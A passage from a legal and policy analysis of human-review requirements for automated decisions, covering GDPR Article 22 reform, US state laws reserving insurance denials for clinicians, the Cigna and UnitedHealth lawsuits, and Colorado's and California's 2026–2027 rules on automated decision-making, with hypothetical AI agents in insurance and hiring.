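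Lawmakers have so far shown little enthusiasm for the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), written in March, says that a first compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop it. A later draft included a recital restating the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In Parliament, a joint draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

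Barczentewicz (2026), who wanted a bolder reform, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the Council is trimming the legal text, adding to the recitals and leaving more to the regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. But much of the broad interpretation of Article 22 has come from courts. Amending the contract exception would not change what counts as a decision under SCHUFA or the Amsterdam test for human involvement.

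The Council was due to settle its position in June but postponed it after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council reached agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change to Article 22. That is consistent with the earlier drafts but doesn't prove that the old wording survived. Parliament expects to have its position in February 2027, and the institutions can't begin negotiating until then. The 2018 rule applies unchanged until those negotiations finish.

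Article 22 could also lose force without being amended. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse people's requests for their personal data if they abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Uber's drivers used such requests in a dispute about their work, and without the data they would have found it very hard to show that Uber's human review was symbolic. An employer might call that use abuse. According to Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, a study by the European Trade Union Institute found that the proposal as a whole weakens workers' data rights.

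## Health insurance laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any decision with a serious enough effect, so companies can argue about which decisions qualify. Several US states have avoided that argument in health insurance by specifying both the decision and the kind of person who must make it. Under the strictest of these laws, only a qualified clinician may deny or reduce care as medically unnecessary.

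American insurers make this judgement at several points. They often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. They also review treatment under way and claims for payment afterwards. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning, for tasks that included prior authorisation. Insurers report using AI mainly to approve care. According to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, roughly three quarters of plans use it for approvals, while about 8–12% use it to support denials.

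### What California's SB 1120 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) added rules on software to an older statute about how health plans review care. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. This requirement would presumably make it hard for a dermatologist to qualify to deny a request for heart surgery.

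The clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The software must also base its output on the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on a group dataset. A plan therefore breaks the law if its software predicts that a patient needs 17 days in a nursing home solely because similar patients needed 17 days, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

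The software may not deny, delay or modify care based wholly or partly on medical necessity, and it may not "supplant" clinicians' decisions. It also may not discriminate unlawfully or "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Read literally, the ban on harm would make a plan liable for any tool that contributed to one mistaken denial, so regulators will probably enforce it sparingly.

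When a plan refuses a request, it must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This modest requirement may be one of the more effective ones, because a clinician who signs thousands of refusals a week could receive thousands of calls.

The Department of Managed Health Care enforces the law against health care service plans, and the Department of Insurance enforces it against insurers. The head of the Department of Managed Health Care can inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure to comply, and must check compliance during periodic visits to each plan. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime. The rules for plans give patients no express right to sue, so a patient who suspects that nobody read her file depends on a regulator to investigate.

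### Laws in other states and the rules for Medicare Advantage

Other states have since passed similar laws. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) and *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026) summarise the most recent ones. The federal government has its own rules for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65.

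| Law | Who must make or check a medical denial | What the law provides on software |
|---|---|---|
| California (2024) | A competent licensed clinician, after considering the individual case | May not deny, delay or modify care |
| Texas (2025) | Not specified in the new provision | May not make a denial "wholly or partly"; may give administrative support |
| Arizona (2025) | The insurer's medical director, using independent judgement | Not mentioned |
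| Washington (2026) | A licensed clinician, after considering the individual case | May approve requests; may not be the sole means of denial |
| Iowa (2026) | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | May do the initial review; may not be the sole basis of a denial |
| Georgia (2026) | A licensed provider, who must review and approve the denial | May take part in decision-making |
| Utah (2026) | A health professional, using independent judgement | May help with reviews if the insurer discloses it |
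| Medicare Advantage (2023 rules) | A health care professional, who must review the denial | May assist if it considers individual circumstances |

Georgia's and Utah's laws take effect in January 2027. Silverboard and colleagues find one principle in the 2026 laws, that an insurer can't rely on AI as the sole basis for denying care. On its own, that is a low standard, because a program that recommends a denial is arguably no longer the sole basis once a clinician glances at one test result. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) is stricter. It requires the medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on recommendations "from any other source", which covers a junior colleague's advice as well as a computer's.

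Like California's rules, the Medicare Advantage rules require insurers to consider the individual patient's information. In a February 2024 memo quoted by the AAMC, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers that an algorithm would not comply if it determined coverage from a larger dataset "instead of the individual patient's medical history". The agency also proposed rules on bias in these plans' use of AI, but KFF reports that the Trump administration did not finalise them.

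Some states also collect data that could show whether clinicians are actually reviewing denials. Maryland's insurers must report every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether software played a part, and the insurance commissioner may investigate a sharp rise. If an insurer's adverse decisions doubled after it bought new software while its medical staff stayed the same size, the commissioner would have good reason to ask whether clinicians were reviewing each case.

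### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which checks whether a test or treatment matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, so Cigna would have had to hire many more doctors.

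Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that Cigna's physician reviewers used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Because licensed physicians were involved even by the plaintiffs' account, a law that required only a physician's signature would not have helped them. They rely instead on a California requirement to examine claims individually.

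Cigna called the suit "baseless" in a statement and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* quotes a spokesperson saying that the claims-denial process "is not powered by AI", and Cigna's chief executive told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial".

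Cigna may be right that PxDx isn't AI, since matching one list of codes against another requires no machine learning. This makes no difference in California, because SB 1120 covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". It could matter in Nebraska, where *Nebraska Statutes § 44-5443* (2026) restricts an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm". An insurer there could argue that the law doesn't cover simple programs, although a patient is no better off when a simple program denies her claim without anyone reading it.

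According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge found that some claims were filed too late and that three plaintiffs lacked standing to allege that PxDx had denied their treatment. Cigna had submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors on that question. A patient usually can't tell from a refusal which process produced it, so she may not learn that she sued over the wrong one until the insurer discloses its records. Utah's duty to tell patients when AI reviews their requests would reduce this problem.

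Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of that date. Both sides were still gathering evidence later that month. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and had agreed to coordinate its witnesses' testimony with a similar case in Connecticut. More than three years after the patients sued, the court had not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

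The US Department of Labor brought a comparable case against a large claims administrator, which KFF's account does not name. The department alleged that the administrator had used an automated process to deny claims in bulk, with no individual judgement of medical necessity. The case ended in a settlement that set up a compensation fund, so there was no ruling on how much review is enough.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

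UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, has a tool called nH Predict that uses records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth responded that the tool helps families and providers plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

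The plaintiffs' best-known figure is an alleged "90 percent error rate", which the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) repeats from the complaint. The complaint bases it on appeals, alleging that more than nine in ten of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. Even if that is accurate, the error rate across all denials could be lower, because the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most. The figure would still be damaging, because a reviewer who had considered each case properly should not lose nearly every appeal, and an insurer that faces so few appeals saves money on the mistakes nobody challenges.

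In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed the contract claims to continue. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a promised review of their insurance claims and that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead. Patients who can't sue under an oversight law may be able to enforce human oversight by suing over a promise in the insurer's documents. But an insurer can easily avoid such suits in future by promising less in next year's documents.

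In March the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026). In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a new September deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. UnitedHealth was still revising its defence that month, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The error rate and the claim that the software replaced human review therefore remain allegations.

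The law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state bills he had seen require a human to sign off without specifying what that means. He expects people to become a little lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. California, Washington and Arizona do specify what the clinician must consider or how the clinician must judge. A review of 1.2 seconds is too short to count as "reviewing and considering" in any ordinary sense, but none of the three states sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per day, and a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove that a review was a formality. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court expected the company to substantiate its claim of human review, whereas American patients have had to litigate for years to get the evidence.

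### When an agent does the work

Suppose an insurer gives a queue of 500 prior authorisation requests to a general-purpose agent, which its vendor sold for office work without mentioning health insurance. The agent reads each patient's records, compares them with the insurer's criteria, writes to doctors for missing documents, approves the straightforward requests and prepares the rest for refusal.

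SB 1120 still applies. Its definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, and its duties fall on the health plan, even when the plan works through a contractor. The vendor's marketing doesn't affect whether the law applies, though it can affect whether an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act. If the agent denies a request on medical grounds without a clinician's decision, the plan has broken the law, as it would have with a scoring tool. Arizona's law applies even more simply, because the medical director must review the denial no matter what prepared it.

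California law is less clear on whether the agent may approve requests. The statute lets a plan's ordinary staff approve them, but SB 1120 also provides that only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", and an approval seems to be one. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, read the law as covering approvals as well as denials. A narrower reading that excludes approvals is probably better, because the sentence refers back to a provision that deals only with denials and modifications, and the ban on software is limited to denying, delaying and modifying care. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) avoids the problem by expressly allowing algorithms to approve requests.

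Letting software approve requests but not refuse them is a sensible compromise, since a patient who gets treatment quickly has little reason to object. But clinicians then review only the requests that the software didn't approve. If an agent has approved 420 of 500 requests, a tired reviewer may assume there was a good reason it didn't approve the other 80.

An agent could also keep someone from getting care without denying it, by asking the doctor for one more scan report and then for a clearer copy. California's ban covers delay on medical grounds, and a plan may request only the information reasonably necessary for its decision. But the normal deadline of five business days starts when the plan has that information, so an agent can postpone it by repeatedly finding something missing. Arizona's law would not stop this because it applies only to denials.

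Summaries are a harder case because busy clinicians want them. The reviewer in California must consider the patient's clinical history, which may run to hundreds of pages. If the agent's one-page summary leaves out a cheaper drug the patient has already tried without success, the reviewer may refuse the expensive one in good faith. It is unclear whether reading a summary counts as having "reviewed" the history. The safest interpretation is that she must at least open the record, and an insurer could build its software so that she can't sign a refusal until she has.

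An agent can also write a denial, including the reasons, for a doctor to sign. A committee version of a Texas bill, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have banned this by barring the use of automated systems "in any way to suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, bars them only from making a denial "wholly or partly". Lawmakers also removed a requirement to tell patients whether AI had handled their claims.

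The change suggests that a Texas insurer may let an agent draft a denial. But a patient could argue that a doctor who signs the agent's draft unaltered has let the agent make the decision, at least in part. In California the order of events probably matters. A doctor who reads the file, decides to refuse and then asks the agent for a letter has clearly made the decision. If the letter is waiting before she opens the file, disagreeing takes more effort than signing, and the draft's medical reasons make the refusal look considered.

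An insurer can also refuse to pay without judging whether care is medically necessary, for example because the policy excludes the treatment. KFF points out that these laws do not necessarily cover such administrative decisions. An agent may be able to make them alone in many states, which gives insurers a reason to describe more of their refusals as administrative. Insurers can also "downcode" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the provider billed. Indiana now requires a health professional to review the patient's record before an insurer downcodes a claim on the basis of AI. The same law bars providers from submitting AI-prepared claims that no person has checked.

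Indiana's rule for providers may become more important as both sides automate. Hospitals use AI to prepare requests and patients use it to write appeals, so the number of documents can grow much faster than the number of clinicians. If a law requires a clinician for every refusal, insurers must then spend more on clinicians each year or give each case less time.

### Support from both parties and federal pressure

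Few rules on AI attract as much agreement across party lines as these laws. Washington's passed the Senate 49 to 0 and the House 94 to 0. In Texas, which Republicans control, the votes were 30 to 0 and 116 to 13. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has also proposed limits on AI in insurance claims.

One reason is that the laws address two things voters of both parties dislike. KFF Health News cites a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI, and a KFF poll that found widespread discontent with practices such as prior authorisation. Doctors, who gain authority under these laws, also support them. The American Medical Association backs state rules that make insurers more accountable for their use of AI. The bills also regulate insurers' conduct rather than how AI companies build models, so they draw less opposition from the technology industry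 than a general AI law would.

The insurers' trade group, AHIP, opposed a Rhode Island bill that passed only one chamber, and it wants a consistent national approach. But many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review clinical denials, and executives say publicly that AI doesn't refuse care. These statements make it hard for insurers to argue that a law requiring the same practice is too burdensome.

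The Trump administration has favoured wider use of AI in this area. It is testing AI for prior authorisation in traditional Medicare in a six-state trial. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order can't displace state law. States seem undeterred, since at least eight passed laws on insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026.

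The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) has limited these mandates far more. Many employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. ERISA generally exempts such plans from state insurance law, and KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in one. State law may therefore require the insurer with 500 requests in its queue to get a clinician's decision for some refusals but not for others prepared by the same agent. Federal law requires a "full and fair" review of refusals under the exempt plans, but the Labor Department has not explained what that means when AI does the reviewing. Monahan (2026), in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, writes that ERISA also gives patients notoriously limited remedies.

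If Congress displaces state AI laws, the wording of each statute could determine which provisions remain. A federal law aimed at AI rules might remove SB 1120's provisions on software, but it would have less effect on California's separate rule that only a clinician may deny care. Arizona's law looks safest because it regulates only what the medical director must do. An earlier version explicitly banned AI denials, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

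## Colorado and California: human review of consequential decisions

Clinician-review laws can be strict because each covers a single kind of decision and specifies the profession qualified to make it. Colorado's and California's rules cover a much wider set of decisions, including who gets a job, a flat or a loan, and no single profession makes them all. Both states let companies automate these decisions but give some of the people affected a way to reach a human. Both sets of rules apply from 1 January 2027.

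### Colorado's first law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes it as the first US law to impose broad obligations on developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. The act treated a system as high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, so the classification depended more on what the system did in practice than on its declared purpose.

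The act's central duty was to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact. People who received an adverse decision could get an explanation, correct their data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

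None of this took effect. Polis signed the act with reservations and asked lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. A state policy work group then proposed a narrower framework, which Mondaq compares with the 2024 act duty by duty.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, arguing among other things that it violated the right to free speech. The US Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI, as part of the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. On 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

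xAI's lawsuit probably added urgency to the repeal, but the legislature had been trying to rewrite the act for most of two years, and the work group had drafted its alternative before xAI sued.

### What the replacement dropped and what it kept

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the new approach "disclosure-based". The table compares the main duties.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
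| Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | Dropped; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Run a risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Give notice before use | Required | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
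| Let people correct their data | Required | Required, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Keep records | Three years | Three years |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the new act also drops the duty to notify the attorney general about high-risk systems.

The sponsors defended the result as a balance. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, they argue that someone who loses a job or a home because of automated technology deserves to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. They also say the bill isn't onerous for developers or for businesses that use AI.

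That is a reasonable defence of what remains, but lawmakers removed the duties that applied before anybody was hurt. Under the 2024 act, a company would have had to look for bias in its hiring software even if no applicant ever complained. Under the 2026 act, much more depends on a rejected applicant reading a notice, suspecting an error and asking for a review. A single applicant can correct a wrong employment date this way, but has almost no way to notice that the software ranks older people lower.

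The new act weakens the right to human review in one way and strengthens it in another. Its "commercially reasonable" standard gives companies an easier excuse than the 2024 act's "technically feasible", because a person can nearly always read a file, but doing so always costs money. However, the new act also defines human review, and quite demandingly, whereas the 2024 act left it undefined, so a company might have complied with a glance and a signature.

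### The definitions

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a ranking, a score, a recommendation or other information. The act's duties attach only to covered ADMT, which a business uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. That phrase has two parts:

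- the output is a factor in the decision, and more than a trivial one;
- the output affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by narrowing the choices.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law firm ZwillGen considers this standard somewhat narrower than the 2024 act's "substantial factor", because the output must affect the outcome, not merely be capable of affecting it. The standard is still much easier to meet than the test in the EU's SCHUFA case, where lenders had drawn "strongly" on the score.

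Under Colorado's act, consequential decisions concern education, employment, residential property, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The act excludes advertising, fraud prevention, and routine matters such as scheduling. In employment, it covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. If Colorado treats Uber's drivers as independent contractors, they would probably have no right under the act to human review when Uber deactivates them.

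A person who receives an adverse outcome can request "meaningful human review". The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and that reviewer must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

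Colorado's law is one of the few on human oversight that forbid a reviewer to defer to the machine. A reviewer who simply accepts the output hasn't performed the review, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. It would be difficult to prove that a single reviewer had deferred, but a regulator could infer deference if a company's reviewers had upheld all of a thousand rejections.

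### Exemptions and enforcement

The act exempts large parts of the sectors it names. Most of it does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include health insurers and most hospitals, except when they make employment decisions. It also treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an older Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. A patient whose insurer uses an agent to refuse treatment therefore gets little protection from this act. Schools subject to the federal law on student records can rely on their existing review procedures.

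Only the attorney general can enforce the duties. He must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he considers a fix possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The act creates no new right to sue, but people can still sue under existing discrimination law. In those cases, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their relative responsibility. Holland & Knight advises companies to check their contracts with AI vendors, because the act voids most clauses that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

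For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, or about two days of work a week. With so little new money, the department will presumably have to rely on complaints.

### The attorney general's rules

The act left several hard questions to rules that Attorney General Phil Weiser had to adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists informal comments until 13 July, a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. Weiser's office issued an interim draft on 6 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that Weiser adopted the rules on 19 November, although they were not yet final in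 early December.

The most important rule presumes that software's ranking, score or recommendation of a candidate materially influenced the employer's decision if the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision. Staney describes a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on the list can't.

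Useful evidence includes an independent review of substantial information other than the software's output, enough time to carry it out, and the authority and expertise to disagree. A manager who reviewed 300 CVs in an hour would have spent 12 seconds on each and would struggle to meet the time requirement. Employers can also point to decisions that went against the software's advice. These decisions are worth counting, but the rule gives a cautious employer a reason to overrule the software occasionally just to have a record of doing so.

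This moves the burden of proof to the company, much as the Amsterdam court did when it expected Uber to substantiate its claim of human review. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, warns that saying a human made the final call "is not, by itself, a rebuttal".

Business groups had wanted a narrower test. In July, the technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's. That is correct, but the legislature chose the lower threshold. In October, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that several of the draft's provisions went beyond the statute, and asked Weiser to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The Chamber's objection to the presumption is weaker, because SB 26-189 expressly allows the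 attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through presumptions, and an employer can rebut this one.

On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. Stronger rules could make a review harder to fake, but they could not restore the duties the legislature had repealed.

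#### What counts as a commercially reasonable review

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows how the attorney general's office first approached "commercially reasonable". The company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable. Relevant factors included the harm, whether it was reversible, the company's size and the marginal cost of the review. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

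The word "marginal" matters because, if total cost were the test, a company could automate so many decisions that it no longer owed anyone a review. Suppose one in ten of the furniture company's 280 rejected applicants requests a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The company would need seven hours for the reviews. On the same assumptions, an employer that rejected 50,000 people would need 1,250 hours, and might claim that it couldn't afford the reviews. The cost of one more review, however, is much the same for both employers.

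One of the draft's examples is less convincing because it is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. In the example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. If the score was wrong, checking the software wouldn't reveal it.

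The adopted rules keep the August draft's ban on AI assistance in the human review, which is particularly important for agents. Without this ban, a company could have responded to an applicant's request by having the agent that rejected her summarise her CV for the reviewer. A company must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. That is fast enough to help with a lease that ends in three months, but often too slow for a job. The August draft would have required companies to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which it usually isn't once another person has started work.

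#### Whether anyone will enforce the law in January

Crenshaw reports that Weiser's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules, or a written guarantee, because such a promise doesn't bind the office later. The statute doesn't make the start date depend on Weiser finishing the rules in time, though Davis Polk suggests that it does.

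The xAI lawsuit creates more doubt about enforcement. Brightmine describes the April order as blocking enforcement of the 2024 act, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement of the new act is suspended. Staney writes that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules on xAI's challenge, which had not happened by early December. An order about the 2024 act might not cover a replacement that lacks that act's central duty, so the hold may be easier to lift than these reports suggest. Even so, a company that ignores the new law in January probably faces little immediate risk.

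### An agent that ranks applicants in Denver

Suppose the furniture company is in Denver, and in January 2027 its office agent ranks 300 CVs and rejects 280 applicants. The agent processed personal data and produced a ranking that decided who got a job interview, so it is covered ADMT. Unlike the EU's high-risk classification, coverage here doesn't depend on what the vendor intended.

The first of two exclusions the company might rely on covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. An agent that puts 300 CVs into a folder and drafts a neutral summary of each might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants does not.

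The second exclusion is for technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to give them information, answer questions or generate content. It applies only if an acceptable-use policy forbids using that content in consequential decisions, and if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for such decisions. Lawmakers evidently had general-purpose chatbots in mind. A vendor can supply the policy but can't control the other condition, because the statute refers to what "a person" intends, and the furniture company intended to use the technology to choose employees. The exclusion also doesn't mention technology that takes actions, such as sending 280 emails.

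The company must therefore tell applicants about the agent in advance, explain each rejection within 30 days and offer human review. If it has no one who can properly review a rejection, it should not have used the agent for this job.

Vendors can avoid their duties much more easily. A developer owes its customers documentation only if the product was marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed to materially influence consequential decisions. A vendor that advertises its agent for recruitment has to describe the agent's limitations and give instructions for human review. If it advertises help with "any task", it can argue that it never sold a hiring tool. SB 26-189 has no equivalent of paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, which would count such marketing against the vendor. Learning that customers use the agent for hiring creates the duty only if that use is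 consistent with the intended and contracted uses.

This leaves a gap in the right to review, because a reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's limitations and principal factors, and the vendor is the obvious source. If the vendor owes the furniture company nothing, the company may be unable to carry out the review it owes its applicants. To improve the flow of information, the August draft required a company that builds an application on someone else's language model to obtain the model developer's documentation and pass it on. But this duty applied only "to the extent possible", and the developer may have had no duty to write any documentation.

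Under the same draft, a deployer would also break the law if it couldn't explain how the technology influenced a decision or accurately give the principal reasons for it. An agent's ranking would be as hard to explain accurately under this rule as under the GDPR. An employer could avoid the problem by having the agent check each application against fixed criteria and record each result, instead of asking it for the best 20.

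Colorado's law is broader than the AI Act on housing. It covers a landlord's AI agent that rejects a tenant because of her pets, which Annex III probably doesn't. It doesn't cover a parent who uses an agent to choose a childminder, because a deployer has to be doing business in Colorado. It also doesn't cover the flat-hunting agent's mistaken deposit, and neither does Article 22 of the GDPR.

### California's narrower definition

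California has reached a similar point by regulation. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decision-making technology under the California Consumer Privacy Act and narrowed them considerably before finishing them. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes a version that the agency's board advanced in November 2024, which covered lending, insurance, education, employment and behavioural advertising. That version also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by producing a score that a manager used as a key factor.

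The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists the remaining areas as finance, housing, education, employment and health care, so insurance and advertising are no longer covered. National Law Review notes that the agency also dropped an example in which a business used a spreadsheet to decide promotions. The rules can still cover a spreadsheet if it replaces a human decision.

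Technology substantially replaces a human decision if a business uses its output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to take a tool outside the rules, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A manager who clicks "approve" on the agent's list fails the second part of this test. A manager who reads only the top 20 CVs probably fails it too, as under the GDPR. If the manager reads all 300 alongside the ranking and is free to ignore it, California's rules do not cover the agent. Colorado's would, unless the company could rebut the presumption.

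California's approach has the advantage of rewarding a company for putting a competent person into the decision before rejections go out, when the result is still easy to change. But the company judges for itself whether its reviewers meet the test. If it decides that they do, it doesn't have to tell applicants about the agent, so they have no reason to question its judgment. Colorado's rule seems better designed because it requires the employer to have evidence for a fact that only the employer can know.

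#### The right that hiring tools can avoid

A business covered by California's rules must tell people about its automated decision-making technology before or when it collects the personal information the technology will process. People can also ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output. The business must let them either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Wilson Sonsini notes that Colorado offers no right to opt out.

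A Californian formally has more choice than a Coloradan, but may have less in hiring. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business need not provide an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to perform, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A company that meets these conditions could let an agent reject 280 applicants without having to offer any of them human review.

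A business that uses a general-purpose agent ought to find the exception hard to satisfy. It needs some basis for saying that the technology works, and a firm that typed one instruction into an office assistant has probably never compared the assistant's rankings with how well employees later performed. An agent that looks up applicants on the web may also consider information unrelated to their ability. A business that uses a specialised test with years of results has a much stronger claim to the exception. But the business again makes the first assessment itself, and a rejected applicant would have trouble disproving it.

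California's rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small furniture company would probably be exempt in California, but Colorado's act has no such threshold and also applies to nonprofits. The business using the agent must provide notice, access and appeal. If the agent can't pause before sending rejections, these rules give the business a reason to demand that feature from its vendor, but they don't require the vendor to provide it.

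### Bills on automated management and laws on frontier developers

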